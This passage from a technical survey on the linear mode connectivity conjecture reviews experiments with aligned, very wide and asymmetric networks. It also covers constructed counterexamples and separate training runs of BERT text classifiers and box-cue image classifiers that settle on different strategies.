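| Network and data | Ordinary with ordinary | Star with held-out | Loss of ordinary networks | Loss of star model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
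| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 1.281 | 0.336 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.905 | 0.756 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.920 | 3.735 | 0.006 | 0.635 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5.948 | 2.794 | 0.711 | 1.380 |

The star model always had lower barriers, and they fell as the number of source models rose, with no sign of levelling off at 50. Something about the star model therefore carries over to networks that weren't used to train it. But the barriers on the harder tasks are still far from zero. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge this and expect more source models and better permutations to help. The conjecture also requires the star model to belong to the set of solutions, which is doubtful in the last two rows because it fits the training data much worse than an ordinary network does.

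These results are also compatible with a convex region, since weight matching may have missed permutations that connect the ordinary networks. The comparison also favours the star model, because Starlight can lower the barriers by changing both the star model's weights and the source models' permutations, while two finished networks can only be reordered.

Varying the width makes it hard to tell whether the low-loss region is convex or only a star domain, because the star model's barriers and the ordinary ones shrink together as networks get wider. In residual networks with 22 layers, the star model's barriers were about a third of the ordinary ones at every width from 1× to 8×, and at 8× both were very small (0.004 and 0.012). No width clearly supports the star shape while ruling out convexity. The star model's barriers would fall below any fixed tolerance at a somewhat smaller width, but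 that could be just because a central network is easier to connect to. A better test would be to align two held-out networks to the star model and measure the barrier between them, since that barrier should be low if the region is convex but could be high if it is only a star domain.

### How much variety one basin can hold

Separately trained networks make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions usually gives better accuracy than any one of them. Many researchers have attributed this to the networks being in different basins. If the conjecture is right, this can't be the whole explanation. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its predictions, so five separate networks moved into one basin this way would form as good an ensemble as before.

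Lion and colleagues asked whether a single basin contains such ensembles. Since alignment hadn't put their separate runs into one basin, they built ensembles of five networks that were connected from the start. One method split a partly trained network into five copies and finished training each one separately. Another, distillation, also began from a partly trained network but trained each copy to imitate the predictions of a different, separately trained network. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-20.

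| Data | Average single network | Separate runs | Shared early training | Distilled into one basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 78.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 62.9% | 59.8% | 62.6% |

On the two harder datasets, sharing early training lost about half the benefit of an ordinary ensemble, but distillation recovered most of it. The random-mixture test showed that the distilled networks were still in one basin, with average accuracy changes between −1.4 and +0.4 points. Lion and colleagues concluded that a basin can hold an ensemble nearly as good as one from separate runs, although finding it may require knowledge from other basins. Distillation closed less of the gap for small vision transformers.

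Distillation may have added less variety than these totals suggest, because it also made the individual networks better. On CIFAR-100, the average member's accuracy was 73.5% with shared early training and 75.3% with distillation. Combining the five networks added 2.4 points with shared early training and 2.2 with distillation, compared with 4.7 for separate runs. Lion and colleagues checked whether distillation improves any ensemble and found that it raised the accuracy of an ensemble of separate runs by only 0.3 points. However, distilled separate runs still gained 3.2 points from being combined, one point more than the distilled networks in one basin.

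The remaining difference is mild evidence that separate runs are more varied than the solutions these methods can reach within a single basin. It is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because training from a shared starting point may explore only a small part of a basin. The ensembles also show that a single basin can contain networks with usefully different predictions, which answers one objection to the conjecture.

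## Widening networks or removing the symmetry instead of aligning neurons

Low barriers after alignment suggest that differences in neuron order cause the barriers between unaligned networks, but they don't prove it. To test this more directly, researchers have changed the networks themselves. Some make the networks so wide that neuron order may stop mattering, and others build networks whose neurons can't be swapped without changing what the network computes.

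### Averaging very wide networks

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different seeds at increasing widths and averaged their weights with and without weight matching. The accuracy of the unaligned average rose steadily with width and came close to that of the original networks. The table gives the midpoint barriers for the widest networks, with accuracy barriers in percentage points. The loss barriers include a correction for lost confidence, explained below.

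| Network and data | Width | Accuracy, unaligned | Accuracy, weight matching | Loss, unaligned | Loss, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The unaligned MNIST and VGG-11 pairs count as connected under the 2-point cutoff that Frankle and colleagues used, and the other two pairs have barriers just above it. On CIFAR-100, the barriers also disappeared as the networks got wider.

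Randomly reordering the neurons of both networks before averaging did no harm at these widths. This check adds little by itself because SGD is equally likely to produce any ordering, so random reordering shouldn't change the average barrier at any width. The more informative result is that random permutations and weight matching gave similar loss barriers in the widest networks.

Weight matching even made the average worse in three of the four cases. The results varied a lot between pairs, and the difference is clearest for VGG-11. This is still odd, because Ainsworth and colleagues reported a zero barrier for aligned ResNet-20s of the same width. Differences in training may explain the gap. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalization, while Ito and colleagues used batch normalization and recomputed its stored averages after merging. Crisostomi and colleagues found weight matching weaker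 than their Frank-Wolfe search on networks with batch normalization, so better permutations may exist here too. Ito and colleagues also trained these networks with a high learning rate (0.4) and strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They didn't test which of these differences matters for weight matching.

### Two networks side by side in one

Each layer of an averaged network produces the two cross terms described earlier, in which one network's weights act on the other network's features. Ito and colleagues found that these nearly vanish in very wide networks:

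$$W_A h_B \approx 0, \qquad W_B h_A \approx 0.$$

They call this reciprocal orthogonality. Each network's signal then passes through the layer without disturbing the other's, scaled only by that network's share of the blend. If ReLU also preserves blends of the two signals (the weak additivity condition from earlier), the same thing happens in every layer. Leaving out biases, the output of layer $\ell$ at position $\alpha$ on the line is

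$$\alpha^\ell f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)^\ell f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

The name for this property is layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. In a network with $L$ layers whose original class scores are $z_A$ and $z_B$, the scores at the midpoint are

$$2^{-L}(z_A+z_B) = \frac{1}{2^{L-1}}\cdot\frac{z_A+z_B}{2}.$$

The averaged network's scores are the average of the two networks' scores, divided by $2^{L-1}$. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the averaged network predicts the same classes as an ensemble of the two. Such an ensemble is usually at least as accurate as either network alone.

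The loss does change, because it depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose there are ten classes and four layers, and the two networks' average score is 8 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of 99.7%, for a loss of 0.003. Dividing the scores by $2^3 = 8$ lowers the probability to 23% and raises the loss to 1.46, even though the prediction is still correct.

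Softmax temperature calibration undoes this by multiplying all the scores by a single number chosen to minimize the loss. Ito and colleagues estimated the number on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. Multiplying the scores is the same as rescaling the last layer, which moves the network off the straight line, as REPAIR does. The low barriers in loss therefore don't meet the usual definition, although the low barriers in accuracy do.

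As $\alpha$ moves away from the midpoint, the exponents quickly make one network dominate the blend. With four layers and $\alpha = 0.6$, network A contributes 84% of it.

The measurements fit this account. As width grew, the cross terms shrank in every layer after the first, and the direction of the averaged network's final scores became almost the same as that of the average of the original networks' scores. The features shrank exponentially with depth only in the MLPs, presumably because batch normalization restores their scale in the VGGs and ResNets.

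### Low rank and weight decay

The cross terms vanish because each wide network uses only a small part of its capacity. A layer's weights have low rank when they respond to only a few independent directions of the input. If a layer responds to 50 directions, those directions contain on average about 10% of a random vector's squared length when the layer has 512 inputs, but only 0.6% when it has 8,192. The wide layer therefore barely responds to the features of an unrelated network.

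ReLU behaves almost linearly for a similar reason. In the wide networks, most neurons barely respond to any image, and the few active neurons in A rarely occupy the same positions as those in B. Where only one of the two networks is active, ReLU acts on the signal from that network alone. Weight matching instead puts the active neurons of A and B in the same positions.

Width alone doesn't produce this arrangement. The main experiments used a weight decay of 0.003, which encourages low rank. Reducing it to 0.0001 brought back large barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and both conditions failed. (A sentence in the paper's appendix reverses the effect of weight decay, apparently by mistake.) Ito and colleagues also tried Sophia, an optimizer that uses curvature as well as gradients, without retuning the other settings. The individual networks improved, but clear barriers remained in every case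 except MLPs on MNIST.

This also explains why the barrier between unaligned students in the teacher-student model of Zhan and colleagues doesn't vanish as the networks get wider. Every outgoing weight is fixed at 1, so one student's output layer responds fully to the other's features and the cross terms can't disappear.

Another possible explanation is that wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. Ito and colleagues moved trained networks in random directions, each by its distance to the network it was paired with, and found that the wide ones hardly lost accuracy. But these random steps left the hidden features almost unchanged, whereas the features of two independently trained networks differed. Tolerance also wouldn't explain why the averaged network's confidence has to be restored.

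Reciprocal orthogonality lowers the barrier in nearly the opposite way to alignment. It requires the two networks' weights to be very different, since identical networks would respond fully to each other's features. Layerwise linear feature connectivity, which *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* found in aligned networks, holds most easily when the weights are similar.

### Permutations that keep networks apart

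Even so, a permutation can help two networks stay out of each other's way. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, looked for permutations that make the cross terms small. For each hidden layer, they minimized

$$\mathbb E\Big[\lVert W_A P h_B\rVert^2 + \lVert W_B P^\top h_A\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the layer's features, $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the next layer's weights, and $P$ reorders B's neurons. Reordering the next layer doesn't change the lengths of these vectors, so the search can treat each layer separately. It is still harder than ordinary matching, because the cost of placing one neuron depends on where the others go. They used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find approximate solutions.

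One version of the method estimates the features from 1% of the training images, without labels. The other uses only the weights and treats ReLU as if it did nothing. The table gives test accuracy at the midpoint, in percent.

| Network and data | Originals | No alignment | Weight matching | New method, weights | New method, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
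| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11 1×, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20 16×, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11 2×, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20 32×, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy barrier disappeared at standard width, and the midpoint network had a slightly lower calibrated loss than the original networks. This supports weak connectivity, at least in accuracy, and shows that a barrier remaining after weight matching can be due to the kind of permutation that weight matching searches for. The ResNets were still much wider than usual.

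With the new permutations, the calibrated loss also stayed low beyond the line, throughout the triangle whose corners were A, the reordered B, and the sum of their weights. Activations don't shrink at the sum, because $(W_A+W_B)(h_A+h_B) = W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B$ when the cross terms are zero.

Ito and colleagues used this to merge networks trained on different data. They trained one ResNet-20 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the remaining five, giving both the same five output labels. Adding the weights after reordering gave a network with 83.3% accuracy on the combined test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two. They also successfully merged an MLP for handwritten digits with one for pictures of clothing.

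These pairs of networks had learned different tasks, so they weren't reordered copies of one solution. A permutation can therefore remove a barrier by keeping unrelated neurons apart, and a low barrier after reordering doesn't prove that two networks learned the same features. Testing that requires examining how their neurons correspond.

### Networks whose neurons can't trade places

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, took the opposite approach and removed the permutation symmetry before training. Their more successful design, the W-asymmetric network, never trains some of each neuron's incoming weights. A layer's weights are

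$$W' = M\odot W + (1-M)\odot F,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $W$ holds the trainable weights and $F$ holds fixed random values. The mask $M$ contains ones where a weight is trainable and zeros where it is fixed, in a different pattern for each neuron. Two neurons can't simply swap their trained weights, because their fixed weights stay behind. Both training runs use the same $M$ and $F$.

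The other design, the σ-asymmetric network, replaces the usual activation function with $\eta(Fx)\odot x$, where $\eta$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The fixed matrix $F$ mixes the neurons, so changing their order changes the output.

The table gives the average loss barriers at the midpoint. The graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network of linked papers.

| Network | Standard | Standard, aligned | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
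|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet 8×, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph neural network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

W-asymmetric networks connected better without alignment than standard networks did with it. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) reports similar results for MLPs on MNIST after adding fixed random noise to the weights.

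This is evidence that interchangeable neurons cause barriers, but the intervention changes more than neuron order. The fixed weights have to be large. In one example from Lim and colleagues, the fixed weights had a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights. Both networks therefore share a large component that stays the same at every point on the line between them. This doesn't bring the trained weights closer together, since W-asymmetric ResNets were further apart than standard ones. The intervention also makes the networks harder to train. In a large collection of small ResNets, average test accuracy was 64.0% for the W-asymmetric ones and 73.8% for the standard ones.

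Another of their experiments suggests that the fixed weights simplify the loss landscape beyond removing the symmetry. They measured the training loss along the line from each network's random starting weights to its trained weights. The loss never rose for any of 300 W-asymmetric ResNets, but it rose somewhere for about three quarters of the standard ones. Both ends of each line come from the same run, so a difference in neuron order can't explain the rises. The same simplification could partly explain the lower barriers between separately trained networks.

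### Symmetries that remain on the data

Removing the symmetry isn't always enough to remove the barrier. Lim and colleagues proved that a suitable mask removes the permutation symmetry even when the fixed weights are all zero. But in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues found that MLPs masked this way still had a high barrier. Aligning their neurons lowered the barrier about as well as in standard MLPs, so the neurons evidently still took on different roles in different runs.

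The explanation is that neurons with different input connections can still be interchangeable on the data. Neighbouring pixels often predict a pixel's brightness, so a neuron with no connection to that pixel can do nearly the same job as one connected to it.

Training will assign a job to the same neuron every time only if giving it to another neuron costs more. The researchers measure this cost by the size of the trained weights needed, since weight decay favours small ones. In the simplest case, neuron $i$ uses weights $f_i + r_i$, where $f_i$ is fixed and $r_i$ is trained. If neurons $i$ and $j$ exchange jobs, the sum of their squared trained weights rises by

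$$2\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2 + 2(f_i-f_j)\cdot(r_i-r_j).$$

The exchange carries no penalty when no weights are fixed, but when the fixed weights are large, the first term dominates and every exchange carries a high penalty. The researchers call neurons "identifiable" when they consistently end up with the same roles after training.

Differences between neurons matter only if they show up on the data. If the inputs vary in $k$ directions, the random fixed weights of $m$ neurons act like $m$ random points in a $k$-dimensional space. Bürgin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the smallest gap between these points is at least of order $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-2/k}$ times the scale of the fixed weights. They tested the effect of $k$ with W-asymmetric MLPs of 64 neurons on artificial data. The table lists the accuracy lost at the midpoint next to this bound, leaving out constants.

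| Directions in the data | Bound on the smallest gap | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

The accuracies come from only two pairs per row, but the trend is strong and in the predicted direction. The theory also explains why fixing the neurons' biases did not work for Lim and colleagues. A bias is a single number, so all the fixed values lie on a line, where many of them are close together.

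Masks that fix weights at zero can work if the data contain no redundancy. In another artificial task, the inputs consisted of two numbers, each appearing in one or more positions. When each number appeared only once, a mask could hide it from a neuron, and unaligned networks connected. With ten copies of each number, the barrier between them was high.

For image classifiers, the researchers compared the activation-matching score of the best permutation with the score for leaving every neuron in place. With large fixed weights, the two scores were nearly equal, so neurons in the same position had similar functions in both runs. This is better evidence for the role of neuron order than a low barrier alone, because it rules out the possibility that the networks merely don't interfere with each other when interpolated. However, large fixed weights also limit the features a network can learn.

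### How much of the barrier comes from order

Very wide networks satisfy the conjecture more easily, even in its literal formal version, at least for accuracy. But reordering their neurons is unnecessary, which weakens the evidence from aligned networks at 32× width.

That evidence still has some value, because whether networks connect without alignment depends on how they were trained. In Crisostomi's ResNet-20s with layer normalization, weight matching removed nearly all of a large loss barrier at 16× width. Lost confidence could explain part of the difference, since these losses were uncalibrated. But Zhou and colleagues measured weight-matched ResNet-20s at 32× width and found that the cross terms matched the other two terms instead of vanishing. Those networks connected because their features were compatible, so alignment did help connect them.

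The asymmetric networks provide evidence that neuron order helps cause the barrier at more ordinary widths. At standard width, fixing some of the weights removed about 70% of the ResNet barrier, though part of that drop may come from the simpler landscape. A poor permutation search can't explain the remaining barrier of 0.93, because there was no search. Either some neurons could still trade places in practice, or narrow ResNets have barriers that order doesn't explain. Checking whether neurons in the same position do the same job in these particular networks would help decide between these explanations.

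## Counterexamples and training runs that reach different solutions

One can construct two good networks that have a loss barrier between them under every reordering of their neurons, but such pairs count against the conjecture only if SGD also produces them. Trained networks that seem to have learned different solutions are therefore more important evidence, although it is much harder to show that no reordering removes the barrier between them.

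### Two networks that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues give a small example. The inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ spread evenly over the square from $-1$ to $1$, and the task is to answer "yes" in the upper-left quadrant, where $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons and answers "yes" when its output is at least zero. The networks are

| | Network A | Network B |
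|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | $\mathrm{relu}(1-x_1),\ \mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1),\ \mathrm{relu}(1+x_2)$ |
| Second hidden layer, from first-layer outputs $p, q$ | $\mathrm{relu}(1-p),\ \mathrm{relu}(q)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(p),\ \mathrm{relu}(1-q)$ |
| Output | minus the sum | minus the sum |

In A, $1-x_1$ is never negative on the square, so the first ReLU leaves it alone. The second layer then computes $\mathrm{relu}(1-(1-x_1)) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1)$. The other coordinate becomes $\mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ in the first layer and passes through the second unchanged. B treats the coordinates the other way round, with $x_1$ cut off at zero in the first layer and $x_2$ in the second. Both networks therefore compute

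$$f(x) = -\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_2),$$

which is zero in the upper-left quadrant and negative elsewhere, so both classify every point correctly.

Each hidden layer has two possible orders, so there are four ways to reorder B. If B's first layer keeps its order, the first-layer weights of A and B are opposite and cancel at the midpoint. Both first-layer neurons then output $1/2$ for every input, and the averaged network always outputs $-1$, whichever order the second layer has.

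If B's first layer is swapped, the averaged first layer outputs $1-d$ and $\mathrm{relu}(d)$, where $d = (x_1-x_2)/2$. Both neurons in the averaged second layer then output $\mathrm{relu}(d)$, again for either order of B's second-layer neurons, so the averaged network computes $-2\,\mathrm{relu}(d) = -\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$.

| Layers of B that are swapped | Output at the midpoint | Where it answers "yes" | Share of the square it gets wrong |
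|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $-1$ | Nowhere | 1/4 |
| Second only | $-1$ | Nowhere | 1/4 |
| First only | $-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ | Where $x_1 \le x_2$ | 1/4 |
| Both | $-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ | Where $x_1 \le x_2$ | 1/4 |

In the first two cases, the averaged network outputs "no" on the whole "yes" quadrant. In the last two, it outputs "yes" on half the square, covering the correct quadrant plus two triangles that should be "no". Every permutation therefore leaves an error barrier of at least 25 percentage points, and all four averages do no better than a classifier that always outputs "no".

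A and B compute the same function everywhere on the square, but they do so in different layers. The failure occurs because a permutation can only move neurons within a layer. Ainsworth and colleagues think the same construction would also work in larger models, such as residual networks in which different layers do nothing.

### Whether SGD would find them

The conjecture covers only a set of networks that SGD reaches with high probability, and Ainsworth and colleagues call this restriction "load-bearing". They conclude that common optimizers favour solutions that can be connected, though they don't know why.

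The restriction has to exclude both networks, because a symmetry of the task makes them equally likely. Replacing each point $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(-x_2, -x_1)$ maps the square and the "yes" quadrant to themselves and turns A into a reordered copy of B. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric around zero, SGD is as likely to end near A as near a copy of B. If it often ended near A, about half of the pairs of solutions near A or a copy of B would be impossible to connect. The conjecture can hold for this task only if SGD rarely finds either kind of network, at least at large widths.

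That is plausible because there is a simpler solution, in which the first layer computes $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ and the second layer passes both through. The same symmetry turns this network into a reordered copy of itself, so it doesn't produce a second solution that reordering fails to connect to the first. Training many small networks on the task and counting how many handle the coordinates in different layers would show whether SGD finds the simpler solution more often.

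### Failures from rescaling

Zhao and colleagues obtain counterexamples from continuous symmetries, which change the weights by any amount rather than shuffling them. The simplest is the rescaling used in the earlier one-neuron example. Multiply all the weights into a ReLU network's last hidden layer by $c > 0$ and divide the weights out of it by $c$. The midpoint network then multiplies the original output by

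$$\frac{1+c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+1/c}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{c+1/c}{4},$$

which grows without limit as $c$ does, although gradually increasing $c$ joins the two networks by a curved path of constant loss.

They extend the result to networks in which one may reorder the last hidden layer. Let $W$ and $V$ be the weights into and out of that layer, and let $h$ be the features that enter it. For a reordering $P$ and a large $c$, the output at the midpoint is roughly

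$$\frac{c}{4}\,V P^{-1}\,\mathrm{relu}(Wh).$$

This also grows with $c$ unless $V$ maps the reordered features to zero, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. The theorem doesn't cover permutations of the other layers, whereas the four-way check of the small example covers every permutation.

When two weight matrices are multiplied without an activation function between them, replacing $W_2W_1$ with $(W_2g^{-1})(gW_1)$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $g$. In a related result, Zhao and colleagues prove that a point on the line between two such factorizations can be arbitrarily far from every pair of matrices with the same product. Permutations are only a few of the possible choices of $g$, so reordering neurons can't be expected to undo the others.

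These failures occur only when the scales are very unequal. With $c = 2$, the midpoint output is only 12.5% too large, and multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same factor doesn't change its top prediction. Zhao and colleagues also prove that rescaled copies have a bounded barrier if their weights are bounded, though the bound need not be small.

Training with weight decay also discourages unequal scales. It penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which for these two layers is

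$$c^2\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert V\rVert^2/c^2.$$

This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, so weight decay favours one value of $c$. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain why rescaled copies matter less than reordered ones. Training can reach only a tiny fraction of the rescaled copies. Rescaling is therefore a good reason not to extend the conjecture to all minima, but it gives little reason to doubt the conjecture for ordinary training runs.

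### Text classifiers with different strategies

Juneja and colleagues found groups of solutions among networks that nobody had designed to differ. They studied BERT, a pretrained text network, after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). All the networks for a task had the same pretrained weights, training data and settings. Only the random seed differed, which determined the order of the examples and, for two of the three tasks, the starting weights of the new output layer.

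The main task was MNLI, in which the network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A network can do well by checking whether the sentences share many words, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The HANS diagnostic set contains such pairs. The researchers used 100 networks from an earlier study. These networks had similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely.

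They measured the loss on 512 examples, at every tenth of the way along the lines between networks. They grouped the networks by the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any segment of the line. Suppose the loss along a line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The usual barrier is zero because the hump in the middle is lower than the endpoints, but the convexity gap is 0.15 because the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.45 between the two points at 0.3. The convexity gap separated the networks more clearly than the usual barrier did.

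The networks formed two groups, with low loss between members of the same group and barriers between the groups. The smaller group had 12 members.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs with the same words but no entailment | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group behaved as if sentences were unordered collections of words. The larger group seemed to use some grammar, but far from reliably, since random guessing would score 50% on these pairs. It did worse than the smaller group on a different HANS test, in which the second sentence is a grammatical part of the first but doesn't follow from it, so the two groups had different weaknesses.

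The results on the other tasks were less striking. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the networks again formed two groups. The groups scored almost the same on the diagnostic set of scrambled questions (0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1), and ordinary test performance distinguished them better. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, all the substantial barriers involved a single network out of 48, which did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

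Longer training didn't merge the groups on QQP. Some networks near the boundary moved toward the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of that group. The groups were still connected in a looser sense, since on MNLI it was easy to find curved paths of nearly constant loss between them. Many points on those paths did worse on HANS than the networks in the larger group.

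### What the text classifiers imply for the conjecture

These results are relevant because the networks in each task had the same data and training procedure. But the runs shared all their pretraining, so they weren't independent, and the conjecture was meant for networks trained from separate random starts. Shared pretraining would normally make networks easier to connect, so a barrier between these runs is more surprising than one between two unrelated networks.

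Juneja and colleagues used the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to search for permutations that align neurons within each attention head (a component of BERT that determines which words influence one another). The search left every neuron in place. They took this as a sign that the groups would remain separate under reordering, but acknowledged that they might have missed a better permutation.

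The search is weak evidence, because shared starting weights can keep each neuron closest to its original counterpart even if another permutation would give a lower loss. A search that optimizes the permutation to reduce the loss would be a fairer test. Still, the difference in behaviour can't come from neuron order, because reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its outputs.

The grouping also depends on how the model is trained. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining and somewhat different settings, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. For BERT, training the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduced the barriers, which suggests that part of the separation came from that layer's random starting weights.

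Juneja and colleagues took the RoBERTa result to suggest that longer pretraining may help, but later work casts doubt on this as a general rule. Kwok and colleagues made two copies of BERT at several points in its pretraining, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and fine-tuned both. On two language tasks, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning started from the final checkpoint, after 2 million steps, rather than from much earlier ones. RoBERTa's other differences from BERT may therefore matter more than its longer pretraining.

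It is unclear how far the text results carry over to images. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may mostly combine local textures and curves, while understanding a sentence requires a structure that spans the whole sentence. If so, SGD may have fewer distinct strategies to find in image tasks.

### Image classifiers that rely on different cues

Lubana and colleagues made image classifiers with different strategies by changing their training data. In one dataset, they added a 3 × 3 pixel box to each CIFAR-10 photograph, in a position that indicated the correct class. In another, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing from the corresponding class. They trained one network on images with such a cue and another on images without it. The networks were ResNet-18s and VGG-13s, each trained from scratch for 100 passes through the data.

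They then tested the networks on altered images. Moving the box to a random position greatly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with boxes but hardly affected the other network. Replacing the photograph while keeping the box had the opposite effect. The two networks therefore relied on different information, though both could classify images with the box in the right place.

A curved path with one adjustable point connected the networks at high accuracy, but the straight line between them had a barrier. The barrier remained after activation matching on images without boxes, and using images with boxes made no noticeable difference.

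This barrier isn't a counterexample, because the conjecture concerns networks trained on the same data with the same procedure. The network trained without boxes does well on images with boxes, but SGD would rarely find it by training on those images, because the box is much easier to learn than the photograph. The hand-built networks are also good solutions that ordinary training on the task would probably miss.

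The failed alignment is also weak evidence about the effect of the cues. Jordan and colleagues saw a large drop in accuracy even when they averaged aligned ResNet18s trained on the same data, mostly because of variance collapse, so a barrier of this kind can arise without different strategies. Training on different tasks doesn't always create a barrier, since Ito and colleagues later found permutations that allowed them to merge networks trained on different classes.

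### Whether a barrier reveals a different strategy

Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no straight low-loss path connects two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture, the solutions must use different mechanisms. They define two networks as having the same mechanism if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the background, leave their loss unchanged.

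They tested this by fine-tuning networks that had learned to rely on the box. At small learning rates, the new network usually stayed connected to the old one and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on it. This suggested connectivity-based fine-tuning, a training method that deliberately creates a barrier. It raises the loss between the old and new networks to a chosen level while training the new network to produce similar features for images with and without boxes.

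The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18 after pretraining on CIFAR-10 with boxes in 60% of the images, then fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes. A network that ignores the box should have similar accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, different photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
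| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the network still followed the box 90% of the time when the photograph showed something else. Connectivity-based fine-tuning nearly eliminated this. The barrier was important to the method. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, the network followed the box over a mismatched photograph 14.6% of the time with the barrier and 81.6% of the time without it.

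These experiments support a link between barriers and strategies, but not the strict rule. Networks A and B in the small example respond identically to every point in the square, so they have the same mechanism under this definition, yet no permutation connects them. The rule holds only if it also excludes solutions that SGD doesn't reach, or allows symmetries that move computation between layers. The reverse rule also fails, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, because all exact solutions of a linear regression problem are connected, whichever inputs they rely on.

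If their conjecture and the Entezari conjecture were both right, a barrier would remain between two sufficiently wide networks after the best possible alignment only if they used different strategies. In practice, a barrier may also remain between networks that use the same strategy because the search missed the right permutation.

### Differences between ordinary training runs

More recent work has looked for differences between runs that nobody tried to push toward different solutions. In an extreme case, Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of ResNets from almost identical starting weights. Weight matching failed to lower the barriers between them, so they argued that tiny early changes lead to real differences in function. They thought better permutations were unlikely to remove these barriers, because weight matching usually helps at least a little with networks from separate random starts.

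Their measurements of the networks' features provide better evidence. They used centered kernel alignment, which compares the patterns of similarity between examples in two networks' layers and isn't affected by reordering neurons. Pairs with less similar features tended to have higher barriers and better accuracy when their predictions were averaged, so these networks weren't just reordered copies of each other. But pairs with no barrier also had somewhat different features, so a difference in features doesn't by itself imply a barrier.

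A wider, shallower ResNet was less sensitive to small changes, which is consistent with width making connection easier. Combining that design with a slower start to training reduced the barriers further but didn't eliminate them. The tests don't show whether a much wider network would eliminate them.

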